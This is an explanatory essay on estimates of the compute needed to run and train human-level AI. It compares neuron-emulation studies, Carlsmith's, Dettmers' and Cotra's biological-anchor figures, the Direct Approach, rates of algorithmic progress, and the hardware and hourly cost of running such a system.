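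These examples favour low estimates, but they may not be typical, because researchers are more likely to report success with circuits that simple models can handle. But the circuits they understand best are close to the senses and muscles, where inputs and outputs are easier to measure. So the lack of similar successes deep in the cortex might reflect poor access rather than greater complexity.

### Copying one cortical neuron

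Another way to measure a neuron's complexity is to see how large an artificial network must be to imitate it. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Bartlett Mel and a colleague tried this with a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of large cell in the cortex. A network with two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body, explained 94% of the variation in the cell's average firing rate, compared with 82% for a network with one layer.

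David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained a network to predict a cell's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond, which is harder than predicting its average firing rate. They fed random spikes into a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex and trained the network on the results. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. It explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and also predicted the spikes accurately.

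Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which responds slowly and lets in an amount of current that depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed its effect from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated how much compute the large network would need to model a whole brain. At each millisecond, each of a layer's 128 channels processes 35 milliseconds of input. The first layer requires 1,278 synapses × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million pairs of multiplications and additions, and the other six layers require 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million. The total, rounded up to 10 million pairs per millisecond, comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

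The best evidence for an estimate as high as Dettmers' is a study that used a completely different method and came within a factor of two of the compute per neuron in his formula. The true requirement could be even higher, since the study's simulated cell doesn't learn and leaves out much of a real neuron's chemistry.

Carlsmith nevertheless gave the result little weight in 2020, because it came from a single, then-unpublished study whose authors expected that a smaller network could do the same job. Later work with the same type of network suggests that the network's size reflects the modellers' choices as well as the cell's complexity. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that accuracy hardly improves beyond four layers. Its own four-layer network had 31 million parameters instead of 9.2 million, mainly because it worked in steps of 0.2 milliseconds.

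The network also received no information about the cell's shape and let every synapse interact with every other, wherever they sat on the dendrites. Byrnes objected to something similar in Dettmers' product. This unrestricted design suggests that a network built to resemble a dendritic tree could be much smaller.

#### A smaller copy

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, built such a network and trained it on the same data. Their model, the ELM neuron, works as follows:

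1. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades over about five milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer combines these traces with the neuron's current memory.
3. The result updates about 20 memory units, each of which fades at its own rate, much like m in the equation above.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the probability of a spike and the voltage.

A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring synapses along 45 branches and passes only the 45 totals to the small network.

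The researchers compared models by how well they distinguish milliseconds with a spike from those without. A model's score is the chance that it assigns a higher spike probability to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The researchers counted 0.991 as good enough, following Beniaguev and his colleagues.

The last column of this table gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for 10^11 neurons. The estimate assumes that a model uses each of its adjustable numbers in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond.

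| Model | Adjustable numbers | Spike score | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10^17 |
| Smallest successful Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1 × 10^18 |
| Standard Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 2 × 10^18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | above 0.991 | 1 × 10^19 |
| LSTM, an older general-purpose network | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^19 |
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^21 |

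The standard Branch-ELM imitates the cell as well as the seven-layer network does, with about a thousandth of the parameters. Most of the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s therefore came from using an unsuitable network. All the figures also treat every neuron as a large cortical cell, although more than half are tiny granule cells. Correcting for this would lower the figures by a factor of two or three but leave the ratios between them unchanged.

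The results also support two of Byrnes' cuts, because the model stores a state instead of looking back over past inputs, and it sums the inputs on each branch before combining the branches. The Branch-ELM became less accurate when Spieler and colleagues ignored which synapses were neighbours, so its small size depends on the structure of the dendrites.

Their method also weakens Dettmers' reason for using convolution. He argued that nobody could learn the weights of a model that updates a neuron's state with differential equations. The ELM uses a simple update of this kind, and the researchers trained it with backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks.

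But the models that need the least compute fail this test. The integrate-and-fire neuron adds up its inputs, lets the total fade and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Its score of 0.912 can still mean many false spikes, because a neuron is silent in most milliseconds and even a small rate of false alarms adds up. Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 memory units for accurate predictions, and their model did much worse without its hidden layer. If every neuron needs this much precision, a brain would take about 10^18 FLOP/s, ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

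The brain may not need such precision. In 2007 Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike among millions in a large simulation, and within half a second the whole network was firing differently. Real brains keep working despite constant random disturbances, which suggests that much of what they do doesn't depend on the exact timing of each spike. Carlsmith guesses that average firing rates are enough in many parts of the brain. But timing differences of a millisecond or less do matter in some circuits, such as those barn owls use to locate sounds.

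A complicated neuron might also do work that would otherwise take many simple ones. Spieler and colleagues tested this by training models to add two spoken digits, played one after the other and encoded as spikes. A Branch-ELM with 67,000 parameters learned the task, but a network of 500 integrate-and-fire neurons with 51,000 parameters did not. The network may have failed because it was hard to train, as its training became unstable on long recordings. The researchers also warn against drawing conclusions about real neurons from such tasks. Still, a machine that replaces each neuron with a simpler one could need more of them.

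All of these networks imitate a simulation of a neuron, and nobody knows how closely that simulation matches a living cell.

### From single cells to whole brains

These results change what Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of emulation imply about required compute. For 10^11 neurons, they estimate 10^18 FLOP/s for spiking neurons (10^7 per neuron), 10^22 for detailed electrical behaviour (10^11 per neuron) and 10^25 with chemistry (10^14 per neuron). The standard Branch-ELM reproduces the output of a detailed electrical model with about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, which is close to the estimate for spiking neurons.

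In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the network is a simulation of the cell, not an emulation. That would be a serious shortcoming for someone who wanted to preserve a particular brain, but it may not matter for a machine that only has to match the brain's performance. However, nobody has shown that the chemistry in the 10^25 level can be compressed in the same way. The simulated neuron didn't include the slow chemical changes involved in learning, so the networks that imitate it didn't have to reproduce them.

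Large simulations of many neurons offer a more direct check on these compute requirements. Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues estimated in 2009 that running a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. Their program updated neurons at every time step but synapses only when a spike arrived. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for very detailed simulations, gave a figure of 10^18 FLOP/s. In 2018 he estimated that simulating a human brain down to its molecules would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

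The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives lower figures for simple models. It estimates that simulating a mouse brain takes 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per neuron, depending on whether the model treats each neuron as one compartment or five. The whole brain would need about 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling Dettmers' estimate down to a mouse gives almost 10,000 times as much. At the same FLOP/s per neuron, a human brain would need between 3 × 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, around the top of Carlsmith's range.

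Memory could be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Simulating a mouse brain takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or one to two terabytes in total. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chip is fast enough to run the simulation but has only 288 gigabytes of memory.

#### What existing simulations can do

The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which researchers have a full map of the connections between neurons in an adult brain. The map covers about 140,000 neurons, and researchers have used it to simulate the entire brain. The simulations correctly predicted how certain neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. At the compute per neuron given for mice, a fly's brain would need between 4 × 10^10 and 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the peak speed of one H100.

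The fly models are the best evidence so far that wiring explains a lot of what a brain does, even in models that leave out much of the biology. They still cover only part of the fly's behaviour. Most brain models omit neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and few control a simulated body in a realistic environment. Models of the worm *C. elegans* include simulated bodies and reproduce some basic behaviours, but they have far fewer neurons than the fly models.

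Simulations of larger brains are based on much less data. The biggest piece of mouse cortex that researchers have mapped in detail is one cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In a human sample of similar size, they have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Modellers therefore use algorithms to infer most of the wiring.

Teams have used large clusters of graphics chips to run simulations of simplified neurons that approach the size of a human brain. These feasibility tests of the hardware and software are useful for measuring how much compute a given model needs, but they can't show whether the model includes enough detail, because the simulated brains don't perform human tasks.

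### Which results would settle the dispute

To resolve the dispute, researchers need to vary the level of detail in models of a brain that performs a recognisable task. Small animals are the best place to start. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends collecting detailed data on wiring, activity and molecules from the same individual worms, fish and flies, then using the data to find out which details a faithful model needs.

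For the fly, researchers could build one model with integrate-and-fire neurons, another with branched neurons, and a third with something like the seven-layer network for each cell. They could add neuromodulators and other missing chemistry separately. Each version would have to predict activity it was not fitted to, control a simulated body, and respond correctly when experimenters switched particular neurons on or off. The point at which more detail stopped improving the results would indicate how much of a neuron's activity a computer has to calculate.

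Researchers have enough compute for this experiment but too little data. Even at 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, a fly's brain would need about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, the peak speed of three H100s. But no one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once with enough detail to see each cell. The closest recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*. Many different settings of a model often fit the same recordings equally well, so researchers also need to disturb individual neurons and measure how the others respond.

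A result from flies might not apply to people, because flies have no cortex and none of the pyramidal neurons on which the estimate of 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s is based. To run a similar test for the cortex, researchers could simulate a circuit of detailed neurons that performs a known task, then replace the neurons with simpler and simpler models until the circuit fails. *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) describes how artificial networks could stand in for detailed neurons and reduce the compute needed to simulate large circuits, which would make this test more practical.

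Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed teaching a single living pyramidal neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith thinks success would be very strong evidence for higher estimates, though Christiano strongly doubts that one neuron could do it. Without such a demonstration, the size of the network needed to predict a neuron is weak evidence of what the neuron itself can do, just as the fact that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer doesn't show that the hurricane could do the supercomputer's work.

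If a brain model built from integrate-and-fire neurons did everything the animal does, including in situations its builders had never tested, the compute used to run it would be enough for that animal's abilities, whatever else happens inside real neurons. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the neurons might be too simple, the wiring might be wrong or the researchers might have chosen bad settings.

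## What it takes to train such a system

The simplest way to turn a running estimate into a training estimate is to multiply it by the time a person takes to grow up. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly Carlsmith's median, then by adulthood it has performed

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

At Dettmers' 10^21 FLOP/s, the training total is 10^30 FLOP. He left learning out of his figure, so on his view even that total is too low. In an ordinary neural network, learning from an example takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing it, because the program also has to work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight.

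The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, a 2025 language model from xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and still listed it as the largest known in September 2026. Companies often keep these numbers secret, so larger runs may exist.

Grok 4's training used 500 times the lifetime total at 10^15 FLOP/s, and five times the total at 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range. If that range is right, developers have already put more computation into one model than a brain performs on its way to adulthood. Too little computation then doesn't explain why the model can't do everything an adult can, and its training must get less out of each operation than a brain does. If Dettmers is right, Grok 4's training used a two-thousandth of the lifetime total, which would make its failings unsurprising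 but leave open how such models do so much with so little computation.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it would take 4.7 years from Grok 4, or until around 2030, to reach 10^30 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, since the trend implied a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026 and none is publicly known. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) considers limits on electric power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays, and concludes that runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030. That is a fifth of the 10^30 FLOP lifetime total based on Dettmers' figure.

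Either lifetime total would be enough only if the machine learned from experience as efficiently as a child, and no current method comes close.

### Biological anchors

In her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated what a less efficient learner would need. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, which had also commissioned Carlsmith's report. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which she takes to mean a system that could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. This differs slightly from human-level AI, although she expects such a system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people.

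She asks how much compute it would take to train the system with the algorithms of 2020. For most of her estimates she uses this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the compute the model uses per second of its own experience. H is the effective horizon, the seconds of experience that pass before the model gets one useful piece of feedback. D is the number of pieces of feedback the model needs, which grows with its number of parameters, P. In one example she uses D = 1,700 × P^0.8.

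The horizon, H, can range from about a second to years. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, so its H is about a second. If a model learned to run companies by running them, feedback on whether a decision was good might take years.

In her example, the model learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. She assumes a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP/s, and a horizon of one hour:

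10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

At 2020 prices that would have cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it.

Three of Cotra's six hypotheses apply the formula to a neural network. She sets F at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the network being less efficiently designed than the brain. Based on existing networks, she expects about one parameter for every 30 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is close to the number of synapses in a brain. The three hypotheses differ only in the horizon, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

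She calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The human ability to learn evolved over generations that lasted months or years, so engineers trying to reproduce it might need feedback over similar periods. But human judges can reward a good decision long before its results are known, and a long piece of reasoning consists of short steps that a model could learn separately.

The **genome** hypothesis keeps F at 10^16 but gives the model only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. Evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into large brains, and perhaps engineers could search the same way. The horizon is 1 to 32 years, but training so few parameters takes much less feedback. Cotra doubts that anyone could soon design such a network, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, compared with 1 to 100 in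 existing networks. She also notes that mice have genomes about as large as ours. If genome size set the cost, the model that learns video games would have cost only two or three million dollars to train, but nobody had managed it despite various attempts.

**A lifetime.** She multiplies the 10^24 FLOP calculated above by about 1,000, partly because existing systems need far more experience than people do. A person would take about 3,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while human professionals need only a few years. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like.

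**Evolution.** The last hypothesis is that training would take as much computation as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed. The earliest appeared around 600 million years ago, or about 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she puts at 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time:

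10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

She then gives each hypothesis a weight, her judgement of how likely it is to describe the smallest sufficient amount of compute.

| Hypothesis | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
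| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime median is 10^28 instead of 10^27 because Cotra cut off the low end of every distribution. She ruled out anything below the 10^23 FLOP that AlphaStar had used, and made values up to 10^27 less likely. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built the system and profited from it. The cut removed about 30% of the probability in the lifetime distribution.

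The weights put the middle of the combined distribution at roughly 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP, about 100 million times Grok 4's training compute. This result depends heavily on the estimate of running compute. In the neural-network hypotheses, a model with ten times the running compute also has ten times the parameters, so it needs about six times (10^0.8) as much feedback, and its training compute rises about 60-fold. Starting from Dettmers' 10^21 FLOP/s instead of 10^15 would multiply the training totals by about 6 × 10^10, bringing the medium-horizon total to 2 × 10^45 FLOP.

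### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that biology doesn't constrain the answer, because a machine may use computation so differently from a brain that the brain's total can't be used to estimate the machine's. He also expected AI to advance through new paradigms that nobody could predict. In *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post on the dispute, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that these two arguments mostly add uncertainty. Yudkowsky went further and claimed that AI would arrive sooner than the forecast implied.

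*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* supports Yudkowsky with an argument about rough estimates. Multiplying five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two typically gives an answer within a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. But if one of the guesses comes from a mistaken idea of how the thing works, the answer could be wrong by any amount, and averaging it with other such answers won't help.

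Cotra replied to part of this in advance by explaining why evolution's total is probably enough. AlphaStar's training used less computation than she attributes to a single second of evolution. At evolution's efficiency, that should have made it about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals, but it was far more capable at its game. This is a good reason to think that engineers can be much more efficient than natural selection, so biology does set an upper limit. The limit is very loose, though, because 10^41 FLOP is about 14 orders of magnitude more than Grok 4's training used, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to any attempt to pick a likelier value within that gap.

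Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that 10^41 FLOP is too low even as an estimate of the compute evolution used, because it covers only nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating the animals' environment, including weather, food, predators and other animals' bodies. Cotra expects an environment to take much less compute to run than the model in it. That is plausible for a model that uses 10^16 FLOP/s, but much less so for a worm whose nervous system uses 10^4 FLOP/s, since even a crude simulation of the soil around it could take more.

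She admits that she may have undercounted in other ways, for instance by leaving out the precursors of neurons. Partly to make up for this, she did not reduce her estimate for obvious improvements on nature, such as smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. Sempere's point therefore weakens 10^41 as a ceiling on the compute needed to copy evolution faithfully, but engineers don't need to do that.

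#### The discount on a lifetime

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, argues that the lifetime hypothesis deserves more weight and that its compute total should be much lower. He assumes, though he says he doesn't exactly believe it, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm but haven't yet worked it out.

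On these assumptions, there is little support for the factor of 1,000. A machine with the brain's algorithm should need about as much experience as a person, regardless of how much AlphaStar needed. The argument that companies would already have built the system also fails, since they can't use an algorithm that nobody knows.

Cotra also supports the factor by noting that manufactured things tend to take far more energy to make than their natural counterparts. Byrnes calls multiplying by another 1,000 for this reason double-counting, because Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s already includes the inefficiency of imitating neurons on a chip. By Byrnes' calculation, a computer at that speed would draw about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain.

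He thinks the right factor is well below one, for the same reason he expects a program written for the task to need less compute than a simulation of neurons. He gives at least a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million once researchers understood the algorithm and had time to make it efficient.

The double-counting objection is fair for the comparison with manufactured things. It doesn't affect Cotra's main reason, because Carlsmith's conversion from neurons to FLOP/s doesn't include the extra experience that present methods require. Cotra thought researchers were unlikely to write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's soon, since the standard one had been in use for decades without becoming much more efficient. She estimates the compute needed for training without such a discovery, whereas Byrnes's estimate assumes one.

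### How the forecast has held up

Cotra combined her distribution with forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to get a date, and the result centred on the 2050s. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that most of the inputs have held up well, but that an error in one of them made the forecast badly wrong.

He relies on John Crox's 2025 review of a revised version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's version added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox replaced the forecasters' growth rates with figures from Epoch AI, which are based on data from 2020 to 2025 and on companies' plans for the next few years.

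| Growth per year | Forecasters | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Algorithmic progress means developers need less compute each year to reach the same performance. Effective compute counts both this saving and the growth in physical compute. The forecasters expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap in the bottom row. With the new rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

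The time needed to reach 10^35 FLOP depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. The largest training runs in 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, which is 12 orders of magnitude less. In a simplified calculation, closing that gap takes about 22 years if effective compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, and less than 12 years if it grows by a factor of 10.7.

Cotra had taken her rate mainly from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognises the contents of photographs. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the simple improvements. She had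 warned that the rate of progress was the part of her model she had studied least.

Alexander points out that correcting this single rate would have brought the 2020 forecast close to what many people now expect. This shows how sensitive the method is to one input. Since nobody has built transformative AI yet, agreement with current opinion doesn't show that training it would take 10^34 or 10^35 FLOP.

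He is also not worried about the strangest anchors, because the high and low ones roughly cancel. Using only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast date. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* objects that a method that takes the nervous systems of worms as a guide to machine intelligence is too far removed from its subject, and that there is no reason to trust its middle values either.

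Alexander argues that recent progress has already ruled out the short-horizon hypothesis, because AI systems can do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, yet are still not transformative. But Cotra's effective horizon measures how long a model waits for feedback during training, not how long a task takes a person. Language models learned a great deal from predicting one token at a time, and they now do work that takes people hours. This looks more like evidence that short-horizon training can teach models to do long tasks.

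The two posts also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm has arrived. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models reason at length before they answer. Alexander considers this too small a change to count. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* counts it, because GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, while earlier generations each used about 100 times more than the last. The change makes training compute harder to estimate, because a developer can now reach a given level of performance with less training if the finished system uses more compute when it runs.

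### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates training compute from scaling laws rather than from the brain. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict how a model's errors shrink as its compute grows. The paper's method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute a model would need before a trained expert could no longer tell a long stretch of its work from a person's.

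A language model's error, or loss, measures how badly it predicts the next token. Part of the loss will never go away, because human writing isn't fully predictable. The rest is the gap between the model and human writers, and it also measures how much evidence each token gives a judge who is trying to spot the machine. So, in words:

length of text before detection ≈ evidence the judge requires ÷ gap per token.

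For example, DeepMind trained its Chinchilla model in 2022 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and DeepMind's scaling law implies a gap of about 0.25 per token for that model. A perfect judge who wants odds of ten to one needs evidence of 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, so it would detect the model after about nine tokens. For the model to go undetected for 9,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, the gap would have to be 1,000 times smaller. Under the same law, each tenfold reduction takes about three million times more compute, so training such a model would take about 2 × 10^43 FLOP.

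Human judges are far from perfect. If they needed 100 times as much text as the perfect judge, the gap could be 100 times larger and the total would fall to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP. This one guess changes the total by 13 orders of magnitude, so the method is no more precise than the anchors, even though it starts from measurements.

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett wrote that this reasoning had convinced him of a hard upper bound of about 10^40 FLOP. His central estimate was 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Later, in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he gave his overall view as a distribution centred on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

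These totals also imply an estimate of the compute needed to run such a system, one that doesn't depend on data about neurons. By a rule of thumb from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, a developer with a fixed compute budget should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A training run of 10^32 FLOP would then produce a model with about 9 × 10^14 parameters. To generate text at the speed of speech, about three tokens a second, that model would need 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which is well within Carlsmith's range. Even a model from a run of 10^40 FLOP would need only about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s at that speed. A model that reasoned at length before answering would need more.

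The compute needed to imitate people, like the compute needed to copy a brain, is only an upper bound on what a capable system needs. The bound holds only if the scaling law stays accurate for many orders of magnitude beyond the training runs it was fitted to. It also assumes that text captures the work in question, so it is of little use for manual work.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines the compute requirement with forecasts of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reran the model with more cautious forecasts of investment and algorithmic progress from the XPT forecasting tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the tournament's forecasters had put the chance of that below 20%. They evidently doubted the method's assumptions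 as well as its inputs.

### Why training totals expire

Each of these totals applies to the algorithms of a particular year. If algorithmic progress divides the requirement by g every year, then after t years

new requirement = old requirement ÷ g^t.

Suppose a system would have taken 10^30 FLOP to train in 2020. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, as Cotra roughly assumed, the system would still take 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2026. If it falls by a factor of 3.0 each year, the system would take 1.4 × 10^27, less than three times Grok 4's training compute. An estimate of training compute is therefore hard to use without a date. The lifetime estimate that a brain does 10^24 FLOP by adulthood doesn't depend on the date, but any claim about how many times that amount a machine needs does.

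Nobody knows the value of g very well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published estimates for the early, most general stage of language-model training that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own best guess for all training is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. Over six years, a rate of 2 divides the requirement by 64, while a rate of 50 divides it by about 16 billion.

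It is also unclear which year's algorithms Cotra's totals describe. To decide how much worse machines would be than brains, she looked at comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays a remark by David Schneider-Joseph that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 20 years changes the requirement by a factor of more than three billion, so her choice of "2020" matters a great deal but has little support.

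The compute needed for training may not fall at the same rate at every scale. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a saving of more than 20,000 times, though this goes far beyond the range of the experiments. If savings grow with scale, developers get the biggest savings only by training larger models, and large compute requirements shrink faster than small ones.

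Better training data may account for even more of the progress than better algorithms. One technique, called distillation, trains a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, an earlier language model, for 3% of the training compute, but someone had to train BERT first. Techniques like this reduce the compute needed to match an existing system much more than the compute needed to train the first system at a new level of capability.

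Grok 4 shows that training compute and ability are only loosely related. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had. If so, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability differs between companies as well as between years.

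## Whether hardware can supply 10^21 FLOP/s at a usable cost

After paying once to train a system, a developer pays to run it for every hour it works. If human-level AI needs 10^21 FLOP/s, someone has to own or rent that much hardware for each system that does one person's thinking. Such a system may be possible to build but too expensive to use, because a person can do the same work for a few dollars an hour.

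### Peak speed

In 2025 xAI's Colossus site held about 200,000 H100-class chips. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, their combined peak is 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, a fifth of Dettmers' figure. Five such sites would reach that figure at peak if they could work as one machine.

The number of chips also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. A graphics chip roughly doubles its speed each time the numbers it handles become half as long. The H100's 10^15 FLOP/s applies to 16-bit numbers. Its successor, the B200, can also work with 4-bit numbers. By Nvidia's specifications, 10^21 operations a second would take:

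| Precision | H100 chips | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1,000,000 | 440,000 |
| 8-bit | 500,000 | 220,000 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 110,000 |

*Research POV* (2025), from Together AI, which sells AI computing, describes clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips as a generation of hardware that current models don't reflect. A cluster of that size comes close to 10^21 operations a second at 4 bits, but reaches less than a quarter of that at 16 bits. Dettmers' formula counts multiplications without specifying their precision. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough to model neurons, in which case reaching 10^21 operations a second would take about 220,000 B200s.

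### The benchmark Dettmers used

Dettmers compared the brain with computers' HPCG scores, which are far below their peak speeds. HPCG stands for High Performance Conjugate Gradients. The benchmark solves a large set of equations like those an engineer might use to calculate how heat spreads through a solid block. It divides the block into a grid, and the equation for each point involves only that point and its 26 neighbours. The program starts with a guess and improves it in rounds. In each round, the computer:

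1. fetches the coefficients of every equation from memory, multiplies them by the current values at the neighbouring points and adds up the results;
2. exchanges values between processors that hold adjoining parts of the grid;
3. adds up totals across the whole machine, while every processor waits for the answer.

This takes very little arithmetic for each number fetched. A coefficient takes up 8 bytes, plus about 4 to record where it belongs, and the computer uses it for one multiplication and one addition. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second, so its memory limits it to roughly

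2 × 3.35 × 10^12 ÷ 12 ≈ 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s,

less than a thousandth of its 16-bit peak. For 200,000 chips the limit is 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s, before any delays in the network. Such a cluster falls short of Dettmers' figure by a factor of about five at its peak speed, and by a factor of about 10,000 on HPCG.

The American supercomputer El Capitan led the June 2025 HPCG ranking with 1.74 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is 30 times the score of Tianhe-2, which Dettmers had used as his starting point ten years earlier, so the top score doubled about every two years. At that rate, the 16 doublings still needed to reach 10^21 FLOP/s would take until about 2057, close to the middle of his three dates.

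But HPCG seems too harsh a test for his own model of the brain. Each number in the model's filter multiplies 50,000 inputs, so a chip can fetch the number once and use it thousands of times. Training a neural network also involves a lot of reuse, and Together AI reports that leading training runs often achieve about 20% of their chips' peak. At 20%, reaching 10^21 FLOP/s would take five million H100s, compared with nearly two billion at HPCG speeds.

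### What an hour would cost

Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at its full 10^15 FLOP/s. The cost of one human-level system then depends almost entirely on whose estimate is right:

| Running compute | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 0.1 | $0.20 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (roughly Carlsmith's median) | 1 | $2 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (top of Carlsmith's range) | 100 | $200 |
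| 10^21 FLOP/s (Dettmers) | 1,000,000 | $2 million |

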